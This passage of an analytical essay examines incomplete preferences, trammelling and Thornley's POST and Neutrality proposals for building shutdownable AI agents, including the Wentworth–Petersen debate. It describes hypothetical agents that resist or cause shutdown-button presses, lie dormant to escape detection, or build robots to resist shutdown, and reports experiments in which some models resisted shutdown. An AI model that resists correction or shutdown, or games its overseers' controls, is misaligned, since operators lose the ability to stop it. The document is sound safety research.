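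Propositions 7 and 9 don't mention classes and still hold. Proposition 9 isn't much help here, since it protects only toppings that nothing beats, and sausage beats all the others. But its reasoning can be extended. Global-DSM rules out one of two unranked options only if the agent passed up something better than that option but not better than the other. Leaving ties aside, the choice between them therefore stays open after every possible surprise if and only if exactly the same options beat both.

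Pepperoni and anchovy pass this test, because sausage is the only topping John and David prefer to either, so the gap between those two toppings is permanent. Mushroom and anchovy fail, because John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but not to anchovy, so that gap can close. If they turn down pepperoni for anchovy and someone then unexpectedly offers them mushroom, they must refuse it.

Outcomes that everyone dislikes do less damage than a shared best outcome, like sausage, which leaves Proposition 9 with nothing to protect. If a week in bed with flu is added to the twelve holidays, comparability is no longer transitive, because the holidaymaker can compare the flu with every holiday but can't compare every holiday with every other. The three best holidays still stay open, since the holidaymaker prefers nothing else to them.

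The original holidaymaker, whose options can include any amount of money, doesn't satisfy the condition either. They can't compare A with B, but they prefer the mountains with $210 to both. Most ordinary gaps are like this. If there is no limit to the money, no holiday is the best in its class. Adding a little money to any option produces one that the holidaymaker prefers to the original but not to its rival, so there is no pair of options between which they are sure to remain free to choose.

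There is also always some possible offer that they are free to accept or refuse. Having given up A+ for B, they must refuse A, but if the trader offers the mountains with $120, they may accept, because they have turned down nothing better. They may also refuse, because the extra $10 isn't enough to make them prefer the mountains to B. Each refusal raises the standard that the next mountain holiday has to meet. How trammelled such an agent becomes depends on whether the offers it gets keep improving, which we can't learn from any theorem about its preferences.

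### Surprises and chance together

Petersen didn't have time to cover trees with both chance events and branches the agent hasn't considered, but suspected that they would not change the main conclusions much. There is some reason to doubt this, because chance creates new ways for one option to beat another. Suppose a week in the city scores 350 on both of the holidaymaker's utility functions. A+ scores 410 and 310, and B+ scores 310 and 410, so the three holidays are unranked against each other. Without chance events, each would be in a class of its own, and all three would stay open.

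Now suppose the holidaymaker can choose between B+ for certain and a fair coin toss between A+ and B+. The toss scores 360 on both functions. They take B+, and the trader then unexpectedly offers them the city. The toss they gave up beats the city but doesn't beat B+, so under a natural extension of Global-DSM they must keep B+. The city has become unavailable even though it was the only member of its class. Comparability is also no longer transitive. A biased coin that gives A+ with a probability of 55 per cent scores 365 and 355, so it also beats the city, but the holidaymaker can't rank it against the fair coin. The best mountain and sea holidays are still protected in this example, but counting classes no longer gives the right number.

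Petersen also noted that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general account of choice under unawareness, even for agents with complete preferences. Economists have made progress on parts of it. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, derived rules for revising utilities and probabilities when an agent becomes aware of new outcomes or states of the world. Dietrich's agents maximise expected utility, so they have no preferential gaps that a surprise could close. Vierø modelled agents whose awareness grows and who know there may be things they haven't thought of, and applied the model to asset pricing. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, studied agents that work with an unfinished decision tree.

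Petersen lists no later paper on awareness growth. The listed working papers are about how to test AI systems that may behave strategically.

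## Is a plan fixed at the start a completed preference?

Petersen's bounds on trammelling count the outcomes that an agent *may* choose. Wentworth replied in late 2023, in the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that this was the wrong thing to count. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) picks a plan at the start and carries it out. From then on, Wentworth argued, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, DSM only moves all the completion to the first moment instead of preventing it.

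### The front-loading objection

Petersen and Chen said that such an agent isn't trammelled, because it could have adopted a different plan. Wentworth thought this changed the meaning of "trammelled". Suppose an agent's preferences gradually became complete over thousands of choices, and nobody could predict which complete ranking it would end up with. People who worry about trammelling would still say that the agent had been trammelled. Wentworth saw no reason to judge the case differently when the preferences become complete all at once.

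The objection matters because designers want to use preferential gaps to keep AI systems from trying to control whether they are shut down. Suppose an AI system has a shutdown button, and a preferential gap between outcomes in which someone presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does. As Wentworth understood DSM, the system would choose, when turned on, either to make sure that somebody pressed the button or to make sure that nobody did. Both plans would be permissible at the start, but the system would then resist any operator who tried to change the result.

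Petersen answered that permissibility at the start shows what the agent doesn't mind. If only A were permissible, the agent would dislike any shift of probability from A to B. If both are permissible, it has no strict preference between them, and so no reason to shift probability from one to the other. Designers who want an agent to leave its shutdown button alone need it to lack such reasons. Petersen agreed that permissibility isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

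He also denied that even a choice the agent actually makes reveals a complete preference. Suppose the holidaymaker can have A, A+ or B, and takes B. This doesn't show that they prefer B to A+, because they might take A+ if they faced the same three options again.

Petersen and Wentworth used "no preference" in different senses. Petersen detects a gap by asking whether the agent may pick either option. Wentworth meant that the agent won't give up either option to get the other. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to have its button pressed would pass Petersen's test, but it would be interfering with the button, which is what Wentworth wanted to prevent. Petersen accepted that nobody wants a shutdownable agent to toss that coin, and said he used arbitrary choice only as a sign that a gap exists.

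### Gaps that behaviour reveals

Wentworth then put the question in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences an observer would infer from an agent's behaviour. Petersen warned that behaviour usually doesn't settle what an agent prefers. Someone who takes A when B is available may prefer A, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between the two. Under uncertainty, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so the observer has to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same behaviour.

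Wentworth replied that the behaviour they wanted from a shutdownable agent would settle the matter. Let A and A+ be outcomes in which nobody presses the button, with A+ better for the agent's task, and let B be an outcome in which somebody does. The agent should never spend resources to move between A and B, or between A+ and B, in either direction. But it should be willing to spend resources to get A+ instead of A, because otherwise it would be useless.

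No complete ranking produces this behaviour if the fee for switching is small. Suppose an agent has a complete ranking and every switch costs f. If it refuses to pay f to go from A to B, it values B at no more than f above A. If it also refuses to pay f to go from B to A+, it values A+ at no more than f above B, and so at no more than 2f above A. So if A+ is better than A by more than 2f, an agent that refuses both switches must have a preferential gap. Petersen thought the argument roughly right and restated it as a test, in which an agent that is both useful and shutdownable reveals a preferential gap.

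The remaining question was whether an agent that follows DSM can keep such a gap in its revealed preferences without being weak or operating in an unusually simple environment. Wentworth called this his main crux. If repeated choice removes the gap, capable agents that follow DSM can't behave as designers want. Petersen had not yet worked out how DSM combines with the other parts of Thornley's proposal, but he thought his own bounds on trammelling were reason for optimism.

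### Every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum

Elementary geometry supports Wentworth. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and three plans, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on those functions. In any pair of plans, each scores higher than the other on one function, so all three are undominated.

Now suppose an observer tries to explain the agent's choice by a weighted sum of the two functions, with weight w on one and 1 − w on the other. The plans are then worth 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.5. Whatever w is, either 4w or 4(1 − w) is at least 2. No weighted sum can therefore explain an agent that picks the plan worth (1.5, 1.5). (A complete ranking by the lower of the two scores would explain it, but that isn't a ranking by expected utility.)

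If the agent can toss a coin to choose its plan, however, the plan worth (1.5, 1.5) is dominated. An even mix of the plans worth (4, 0) and (0, 4) is worth (2, 2), which is better on both functions. Any coin that gives (4, 0) with a probability between 3/8 and 5/8 also beats (1.5, 1.5) on both. The undominated plans are now the mixes of (4, 0) and (0, 4), including those two plans themselves. The two scores of each of these plans add up to 4, the highest total available, so they all maximise the equally weighted sum.

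This holds for any decision tree with finitely many unmixed plans. The geometry is the same as in the complete class theorem, with weights on the utility functions in place of probabilities. Mixing matters because it removes any dents, such as the one at (1.5, 1.5), from the edge of the set of achievable scores. We can always choose weights that are all positive.

Because the weights are positive, the weighted sum completes the agent's preferences. An agent that carries out an undominated plan therefore does something that an agent with complete preferences might have done.

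The same weights also explain its later choices, as long as its plans don't affect the probabilities of chance events. As with Petersen's third proposition, if a better later step existed, there would have been a better plan at the start. This is Wentworth's claim that the agent acts from the start as if its preferences were complete. Nau represents incomplete preferences by a convex set of expected utilities, which is a set that contains every weighted average of its members. In effect, the agent picks one member of this set at the start and acts on it from then on.

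The weights need not be unique. If the plan worth (1.5, 1.5) were worth (2.5, 2.5) instead, it would maximise every weighted sum with w between 3/8 and 5/8. An observer who saw the agent choose it would learn only that w lay in this range.

Coin tosses also undermine part of Petersen's reply. He said that an agent doesn't care whether it gets one permissible option for certain or an even chance of two others. This is true if the agent's preferences are complete, because all the permissible options then have the same utility, as does any mixture of them. But an agent with incomplete preferences may regard plans worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) as permissible when it can't mix them, yet strictly prefer an even chance of the first two to the last. So an agent can have a reason to shift probability among options even if it has no strict preference between any two of them.

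Petersen's framework gives every tree only finitely many plans. This excludes plans that use the agent's own coin tosses, so DSM as he states it permits the plan worth (1.5, 1.5). A designer can't rely on this exclusion, because any capable agent can toss a coin or let its choice depend on an event it can't predict.

### Two menus that no single ranking fits

A reader of the article asked for a case in which one can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences as having complete ones. Petersen offered two menus:

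- From {A, A+, B}, the holidaymaker may take A+ or B.
- From {A+, B, B+}, they may take A+ or B+.

A complete ranking that permits both A+ and B on the first menu must rank them as equally good. Since B+ is better than B, it must also rank B+ above A+, which requires the holidaymaker to take B+ from the second menu. So no complete ranking can be right about both menus, as the incomplete preferences are.

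The test shows that Petersen is right: the weights that explain one plan don't amount to a complete ranking for every problem the agent might face. They are specific to that plan, and the agent could have adopted another plan or faced another tree. But the test compares what the agent *may* do on each menu, and Wentworth was asking what it does. To show through behaviour that no complete ranking fits, the holidaymaker would have to take B from the first menu and A+ from the second. A complete ranking would then have to put B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+, which contradicts B+ being better than B.

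Planning ahead would rule this out if the holidaymaker knew that a fair coin would decide which menu they get. The plan that would expose the gap is to take B from the first menu and A+ from the second, which scores 355 on both of the utility functions used throughout. It is dominated by the plan to take A+ from the first menu and B+ from the second, which scores 360 on both.

Petersen also built a case with two choices in a row, which turns out the same way. The agent chooses A or B+, then A+ or B, and keeps both. The order in which it gets them doesn't matter, and in this case the scores for the two holidays are added together.

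| First choice | Second choice | Function favouring mountains | Function favouring sea | Under DSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 810 | 610 | Allowed |
| B+ | A+ | 720 | 720 | Allowed |
| B+ | B | 610 | 810 | Allowed |
| A | B | 700 | 700 | Ruled out |

As Petersen pointed out, no complete ranking of the holidays permits all three of the allowed plans. It would have to make A as good as B+ and A+ as good as B, which is impossible because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. Yet each allowed plan, taken alone, fits some complete ranking. Someone who favours the mountains would take A and then A+, someone who favours the sea would take B+ and then B, and someone with nearly balanced tastes would take B+ and then A+. The only plan that fits no complete ranking is to take A over B+ and then B over A+. DSM rules it out because the holidaymaker could have had one mountain week and one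 sea week with $10 more on each.

The gap can still appear if the agent treats the menus as unconnected problems. A designer could look for it by running separate copies of an AI system, one on each menu, and might see one copy take B over A+ while the other takes A+ over B+. But a system that picked a complete ranking at random each time it started could produce the same results. Wentworth described an agent that follows DSM in similar terms.

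Another commenter accepted that incomplete preferences are useful for predicting what agents do, but doubted that they help design better agents. If one can always explain an agent's decision afterwards as the choice of an agent with complete preferences, the commenter wrote, "let's just build that complete agent".

This argument doesn't yet establish its conclusion, because the explanation fits only one plan in one tree. A designer who built in those weights would get an agent that used them everywhere. In a new problem, that agent would reliably pay to move from A to B, or from B to A, whenever the price was low enough, while the original agent might have declined both trades. The commenter's point works better as a dilemma. If an agent's behaviour never reveals a gap in its preferences, complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour. If its behaviour does reveal a gap, no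 agent with a complete ranking of the same outcomes could copy it, but the designer then has to explain how the agent avoids dominated plans.

### Reaching A+ by way of B

Another objection in the same thread doesn't depend on weights. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. If it refuses the first swap, it gives up a sure gain, but if it accepts, it deliberately enters a state that it supposedly has no preference about entering.

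The objector applied this to the shutdown button. Suppose an AI system is running (A) and could arrange to be inactive for a while (B) and later restart in a better position (A+). It might lie dormant to escape detection, for example, though the objector didn't claim that this was likely. People had hoped that a system with gaps would improve its position only within whichever class of states it was in, and would never act to move itself into another class or to avoid being moved. The objector's point was that an agent that looks ahead doesn't behave like this.

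Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B. Neither dominates the other and neither has become mandatory, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The objector answered that the agent's *first* choice is still forced. DSM doesn't allow it to keep A, because A+ is available later, so it reliably gives up A for B even though it can't compare the two.

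Both statements are true. After the swap, the holidaymaker may stop at B, because they don't strictly prefer A+ to B. But they were required to make the swap because they strictly prefer A+ to A. An agent with a preferential gap between two final outcomes need not be neutral about passing through one of them on the way to something else. Petersen's results concern which outcomes an agent may end up with, while the objector was talking about the route.

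The objector also considered an agent that uses its starting point to break ties: it trades only if this leads to something it prefers to what it holds. If it starts with A, it goes through B to A+, and if it starts with B, it stays there. The agent never ends up in a different class of outcomes from the one it started in, which looks like the neutral behaviour people wanted. But if it starts with its button unpressed, it will take whatever steps lead to the best outcome in which the button is unpressed, which may include stopping anyone from pressing it. The objector called this goal-directed in the worrying sense, whether or not it counts as trammelling by Petersen's definition.

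The objection shows that a gap between end states isn't enough to make an agent leave its button alone, but it leaves open whether other preferences could. An agent can care about whole histories, and a history in which it lies dormant and then restarts is different from one in which it works without a break. A designer could try to make the agent disprefer every history in which it tampers with the button. But the designer would then have to supply a strict preference about tampering in addition to the gap.

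Petersen replied more formally to the suggestion that such an agent would bind itself to the kind of contract *Why Not Subagents?* describes. His results imply that no commitment could make the agent better off by its own preferences than DSM already does, and he asked for an example of a commitment the agent would strictly prefer. The objector replied that the agent has nothing left to gain because it is already making those trades. This seems right, since an agent that compares whole plans can trade a loss in one branch for a gain in another without any contract. Petersen's invulnerability result still holds, and it is also the reason to expect the agent to use every route to a sure gain, including routes through B.

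### Preferences fed into a rule and preferences revealed by it

Wentworth summarised what he had learned from the exchange in a later post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He distinguishes the preferences a designer feeds into a decision rule from the preferences the resulting agent reveals, which can differ. For example, a designer might put in a gap between B and A− and choose DSM as the rule, but after giving up A the agent will reliably take B over A−.

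An observer who infers preferences from behaviour also uses a rule, roughly that an agent spends resources to move from Y to X if and only if it prefers X to Y. The designer can choose the agent's decision rule but not the observer's, because the observer's rule describes the behaviour that matters for shutdown. Wentworth drew this distinction in reply to Thornley, who had said that the problem in *Why Not Subagents?* came from one short-sighted decision rule. Wentworth agreed that changing the agent's rule might help, but said that someone still has to show that the agent's revealed preferences would be incomplete under the new rule.

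The post describes how the gap could disappear, and a commenter supplied numbers for an example. If the agent does nothing, then out of a hundred equally likely futures, 40 will end in A−, 10 in A+ and 50 in B, where B again means that someone presses the button. The agent can commit to causing a press in 30 of the futures headed for A− and preventing one in 30 of those headed for B, which then end in A+. Now 10 futures end in A−, 40 in A+ and 50 in B. The agent has gained by its own preferences without changing how often the button gets pressed, but it has interfered in 60 of the hundred futures.

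One reader asked why this would be bad if the overall chance of a press stays the same. The answer was that operators want to decide *when* to press the button. The agent has caused presses they didn't want and prevented presses they did want, and the two don't cancel out.

Petersen claimed that the revealed preferences of an agent following DSM are immune to this, because the rule will always leave the agent free to choose between some relevant options. Wentworth proposed that they check this claim by working through a case in which the agent sometimes gets chances to go from A to B, and from B to A+, and can commit itself in advance.

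We can build such a case from the holidaymaker's numbers. A fair coin toss determines whether they start with A, which they can swap for B, or with B, which they can swap for A+. We assume for now that the swaps are free.

| Plan | Function favouring mountains | Function favouring sea |
|---|---|---|
| Make neither swap | 350 | 350 |
| Swap A for B, but keep B | 300 | 400 |
| Keep A, but swap B for A+ | 405 | 305 |
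| Make both swaps | 355 | 355 |

DSM forbids making neither swap, because making both dominates it. The rule permits the other three plans, so in one sense Petersen is right that the agent keeps its freedom. But the forbidden plan is the only one in which the agent leaves things as they are. If B means that someone presses the button, the agent has to interfere in at least one direction.

If each swap costs more than $5, making both swaps scores less than 350 on both functions, so the holidaymaker may keep A, but doesn't have to. At $20 a swap, for example, the rule also permits them to pay to swap A for B and stop there, which scores 290 and 390. Refusing both swaps at these prices doesn't reveal a gap in their preferences either, since someone with complete preferences who valued B at exactly $5 more than A would also refuse them. At $1 a swap, refusing both would reveal a gap, because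 A+ is better than A by more than the cost of two swaps, but it would also be a dominated plan.

The weighted-sum result implies that this conflict is general. Suppose an agent foresees its whole decision tree, can randomise, compares gambles by their expected scores on a fixed set of utility functions, and can't affect the probabilities of chance events just by planning. If it avoids dominated plans, its behaviour in that tree fits some completion of its preferences. Under these conditions Wentworth's front-loading objection succeeds, even though Petersen is right that no single completion allows everything the agent was permitted to do.

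So anyone who wants the gap to show in an agent's behaviour has to give up one of the conditions. Surprises can expose a gap, but a designer can't arrange for an agent to be surprised whenever it matters. Thornley's reply to Wentworth relies on a different way of comparing gambles, which looks separately at each time shutdown might come. If interfering with the button would leave the agent even slightly worse off at any one of those times, interfering no longer dominates leaving the button alone.

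## Preferential gaps and shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses the button,
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Nate Soares and three colleagues posed a broader version of this problem in 2015 and didn't find a solution. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is a post that sets out Thornley's own proposal. In the comments, he says Soares and his colleagues failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which they thought coherence arguments required.

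### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley made the difficulty precise in a 2024 article for *Philosophical Studies*, with a proof about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or block it. Under certain assumptions, the agent will reliably block the button if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and reliably press it if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed. The assumptions include that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons by backward induction and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects.

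So the agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way, and a second theorem shows that complete preferences make this rare. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Suppose a money-making agent prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $20 to an equally long one in which it makes $19, and has no preference between the $19 trajectory and some short one. If its preferences are complete, it is indifferent between those last two, so it must prefer the $20 trajectory to the short one. It can therefore lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the two long ones. A useful agent will have preferences among many long trajectories, so it will care about the time of shutdown in nearly all comparisons between a short trajectory and a long one.

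Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows shutdown is difficult when it matters most. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an AI system evidence that continuing may be catastrophic, and a system that cares about catastrophes or human wishes may then prefer to comply.

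Thornley answers that developers may fail to make a system care about these things. They may mistakenly reward tampering they didn't notice, or the system may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering they punished. Thorstad replies that a system can fall well short of doing everything we want without causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The evidence Thorstad cites is mixed. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. Thornley's proposal is meant for a system that understands the request but doesn't care about it.

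### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley submitted the proposal to a contest in 2023 as the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and later renamed it after its central condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown, and never shutting down counts as a separate length. The money-making agent can then prefer a long trajectory with $20 to a long one with $19, and have a preferential gap between each of these and the short trajectory.

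These gaps are more extreme than the holidaymaker's. An extra $5,000 would settle the choice between mountains and sea, but perhaps no sum would settle the choice between early and late shutdown. Thornley sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum size. The extreme gaps also divide trajectories into comparability classes, one for each length. Petersen's bound on trammelling requires such classes, and most ordinary gaps don't produce them.

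For Thornley, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025; revised July 2026) argues that this doesn't imply a POST-agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a capable agent will always be choosing between gambles, and every action will leave some chance of every trajectory length. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never change its mind about it, whatever evidence it saw, and would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities, so to predict what the agent will do, we need to know how it ranks such gambles.

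### Comparing gambles length by length

Suppose an agent can do nothing, or spend some resources on making a late shutdown more likely.

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, with probability 50% | 20, with probability 50% | 15 |
| Resist | 9, with probability 10% | 19, with probability 90% | 18 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists, because resisting has an expected utility of 18 and doing nothing has 15. But for any given shutdown time, doing nothing is better. It yields 10 rather than 9 if shutdown comes early, and 20 rather than 19 if it comes late.

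The February 2024 post turned this comparison into a principle called *Timestep Dominance*. One gamble *timestep-dominates* another if its expected utility is at least as high given shutdown at each possible time, and higher given shutdown at some time. An agent that follows the principle prefers the dominating gamble, so here it does nothing.

At that stage, Thornley planned to train agents to satisfy both principles, and hoped POST would make Timestep Dominance easier to learn. The 2025 paper instead derives a similar condition, *Neutrality*, from POST and some further assumptions. When two gambles could lead to the same lengths, a neutral agent reliably chooses one if it weakly prefers that gamble given each length and strictly prefers it given at least one. In particular, it never gives anything up just to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

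The derivation begins by extending POST from trajectories to gambles, so that the agent has preferences only between gambles with exactly the same possible lengths. For gambles with no length in common, Thornley assumes *Negative Dominance*: an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Gambles with some lengths in common need a longer argument. Consider six gambles over three equally likely states:

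| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Gamble A (the letters here don't refer to the holidays) gives a better result than gamble B in two states, and in the third the agent can't compare their results. The same is true of B and C, C and D, and so on through F and A. An agent that preferred one gamble to another on these grounds would have circular preferences, which Thornley assumes the agent doesn't have. He also assumes *Non-Arbitrariness*, roughly that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping gambles would have them in cases as favourable as these. It follows that the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping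 gambles. If two states out of three seems too few, one can build a similar circle with more states, in which each gamble gives a better result than the next in nearly all of them.

The remaining assumption is *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. The server offers to tilt the wheel towards one of them for a dollar. Thornley says you will prefer to keep your dollar, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have preferential gaps between them. POST-agents have no preference between gambles of different lengths, so by the same reasoning they won't give anything up to shift the odds between lengths. This gives Neutrality.

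This assumption is less plausible in some cases than in the ice cream example. Suppose the holidaymaker will get the mountains or the sea, each with a probability of 50%, and can pay $1 to make the mountains 90% likely. On their two utility functions, refusing scores 350 and 350, while paying scores 389 and 309. Neither choice dominates the other, so Petersen's way of comparing gambles allows them to pay, whereas Thornley's assumption requires them to refuse. The assumption seems right for someone who doesn't care which flavour they get, but less obvious for someone torn between two careers, who may be glad to pay a little to influence the outcome.

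For predicting AI systems, it matters more whether training would produce agents that satisfy the assumption. Thornley expects that it would, because users will dislike paying for such shifts. For example, a robot fetching coffee wastes its user's money if it bribes a barista to hand it one of two identical cups, so training will discourage this.

For neutrality to ensure that an agent won't resist shutdown, there must be, for every way of resisting, a way of allowing shutdown that the agent weakly prefers given each length and strictly prefers given at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since the time, energy and computing power used to block a button could have gone towards the agent's goal. If this condition holds and the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, as he also assumes, the agent never resists.

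### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose the agent in the example can invest, which lowers the value of early shutdown from 10 to 9 but raises the value of late shutdown from 20 to 25. Neither investing nor doing nothing is better for both shutdown times. An agent that chose at random in all such cases wouldn't be very useful.

Under *Neutrality+*, the agent works out its expected utility given each possible length, adds these up, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. The total is 34 for investing, 30 for doing nothing, and 28 for resisting shutdown, so the agent invests. The total for resisting shutdown is the same however likely it makes late shutdown.

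To derive this, Thornley adds four assumptions to Neutrality:

- Among gambles that all lead to the same single length, the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness. This gives it a utility function for each length.
- The *Ramsey Yardstick* puts these functions on a common scale. A gain in early utility equals a gain in late utility if the agent is indifferent about which of them to add to an even gamble between early and late shutdown.
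- Weak preference is transitive.
- Suppose the agent is indifferent between two gambles with the same probabilities of each length. It stays indifferent if each becomes the same-sized part of a larger gamble whose other part is the same in both cases. (This is a weak form of Independence.)

The numbers above illustrate the proof. Let (9, 25) stand for investing and (10, 20) for doing nothing. Each can lead to early shutdown with any probability between 0 and 1.

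1. Consider an even gamble worth (8, 24). By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to this gamble, because 9 is more than 8 and 25 is more than 24.
2. Now take 3 from the late value and add it to the early one, giving an even gamble worth (11, 21). By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between the two even gambles.
3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (11, 21) to doing nothing, because 11 is more than 10 and 21 is more than 20.
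4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to doing nothing.

With more than two lengths, the weak form of Independence permits rebalancing two at a time without changing the others. The probabilities of early and late shutdown drop out because Neutrality does not depend on them.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. It doesn't have to believe this, and can know that blocking the shutdown button would work. It can still make long-term plans, just as people would if they knew that nothing they did could change their chance of dying on any given day. Designers can choose how much weight the agent gives to each possible length of time before shutdown. To make it act as if one length were half as likely as another, they can train it to treat a dollar at that length like 50 cents at the other.

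### Where commitment comes in

Thornley relies on rules that depend on the options an agent had earlier, such as the Caprice Rule, to protect POST-agents from money pumps. On its own, such a rule can make an agent give up something it values to postpone its shutdown.

Suppose an agent knows exactly where each choice leads. It turns down an early shutdown worth 10 for a late one worth 20. It then unexpectedly learns that it will shut down early with only 9 unless it pays 1 to stay on, which would leave it with 19. It has a preferential gap between 9 early and 19 late. But 9 early is worse than the 10 early it turned down, so Thornley's original rule forbids it to accept 9 early, and it must pay to stay on.

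This can't happen if the agent is uncertain about the time of shutdown and paying only shifts the probabilities of different shutdown times. By Neutrality, the agent then strictly prefers not to pay, and neither Thornley's rule nor Petersen's requires an agent to act against a strict preference. So following these rules to avoid money pumps gives a neutral agent no reason to pay for a different shutdown time.

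More stubborn forms of commitment are dangerous. A commenter on the 2024 post imagined an agent that learned to choose between lengths at random, but chose only once, at the start, and then planned everything around that length. It would kill anyone who was about to upset the plan. This is close to Wentworth's worry about an agent that fixes its plan at the start. Thornley accepted the point, but replied that developers could notice this behaviour, because they can see from a network's outputs whether it is still choosing at random, and could probably train against it.

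#### Managing the news

Another problem arises if the agent can bind itself before it learns something. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, the agent is equally likely to get good or bad news. After bad news, it will shut down late with $2. After good news, it will probably shut down early with $2, but has a one-in-five chance of shutting down late with $5. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good, raising that chance to four in five.

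| Plan | Average given early shutdown | Average given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot for free | $2 | $3.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | $1 | $2.33 |

If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it. The robot makes late shutdown more likely only when late shutdown would turn out well, so it raises the average outcome given late shutdown. Wentworth's example has the same structure. The agent causes button presses in some futures and prevents them in others, which improves the average outcome given that nobody presses the button.

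The agent doesn't build the robot at a price of $1, but Neutrality+ requires it to build it at any price below about 42 cents. So a neutral agent will sometimes pay to change the time of its shutdown, if the change depends on news it hasn't yet received.

Thornley stresses that the agent needs some way to bind itself. Once the good news has arrived, resisting at any cost is worse given each length, so the agent won't do it. McClennen's resolute agent needs no robot, because it can plan to resist after good news and keep to the plan against its later preferences. An agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, or that keeps its plans only when it doesn't prefer to depart from them, would drop the plan. So the proposal requires an agent that keeps its plans when it has no preference about them but drops them when it prefers something else.

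The agent's preferences also violate Independence. After good news, the agent prefers not to resist, but beforehand it prefers a gamble that includes resisting after good news. Gustafsson has money pumps against such preferences, and Thornley grants that these might lead agents to change their preferences and start resisting shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult and to use up resources, and says that a neutral agent would make them in the way that uses the fewest resources, which would probably be easy to notice. The most attractive change may also be fairly harmless, because an agent can raise its average given late shutdown by shutting itself down at once after all but the very best news, and after that it gains little by also resisting.

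#### How much incompleteness survives

A POST-agent's preferences are incomplete over the set of all gambles. But under Neutrality+, the agent can rank any two gambles that could lead to the same trajectory lengths. Thornley argues that a capable agent will face only gambles like these once deployed, so he accepts that its preferences over its actual options will be complete. Developers create the agent's preferential gaps by training it on choices between trajectories of different lengths, and these gaps later ensure that it ignores the probabilities of those lengths.

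This complete ranking is still not that of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. In the worked case, the agent wouldn't pay 1 to raise the probability of late shutdown from 50% to 90%, even if late shutdown were worth 40 instead of 20. With late shutdown worth 20, it also wouldn't pay 1 to lower the probability from 50% to 10%. An expected-utility maximiser that refused both offers and valued the fee at 1 in every outcome could value the late outcome worth 40 at most 5 above the one worth 20, but the POST-agent values it 20 higher.

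Wentworth said this kind of behaviour would reveal a preferential gap. His argument that the gap would disappear doesn't apply here, because Thornley's agent doesn't compare gambles by their expected scores on a fixed set of utility functions. The agent can have complete preferences over its options and still not care when it is shut down, but doing so violates Independence.

Trammelling also matters less than it did in 2024, when Thornley wrote that agents with preferential gaps would eventually act as if their preferences were complete if they faced enough varied choices. Trammelling affects only choices between options the agent can't rank, and a neutral+ agent never faces such a choice if every action leaves some chance of every trajectory length.

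The agent might still deliberately fill its preferential gaps and start to care about shutdown. Thornley had conceded to Wentworth that agents have no reason to protect their gaps. The 2024 post gives a partial answer. Filling a gap uses resources and gains the agent nothing at any particular trajectory length, so a neutral agent won't do it. The exception is when the pressure to fill gaps comes from violating Independence, because an agent that changed its preferences in advance could then do better given late shutdown.

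### When resistance is free or seems worthwhile

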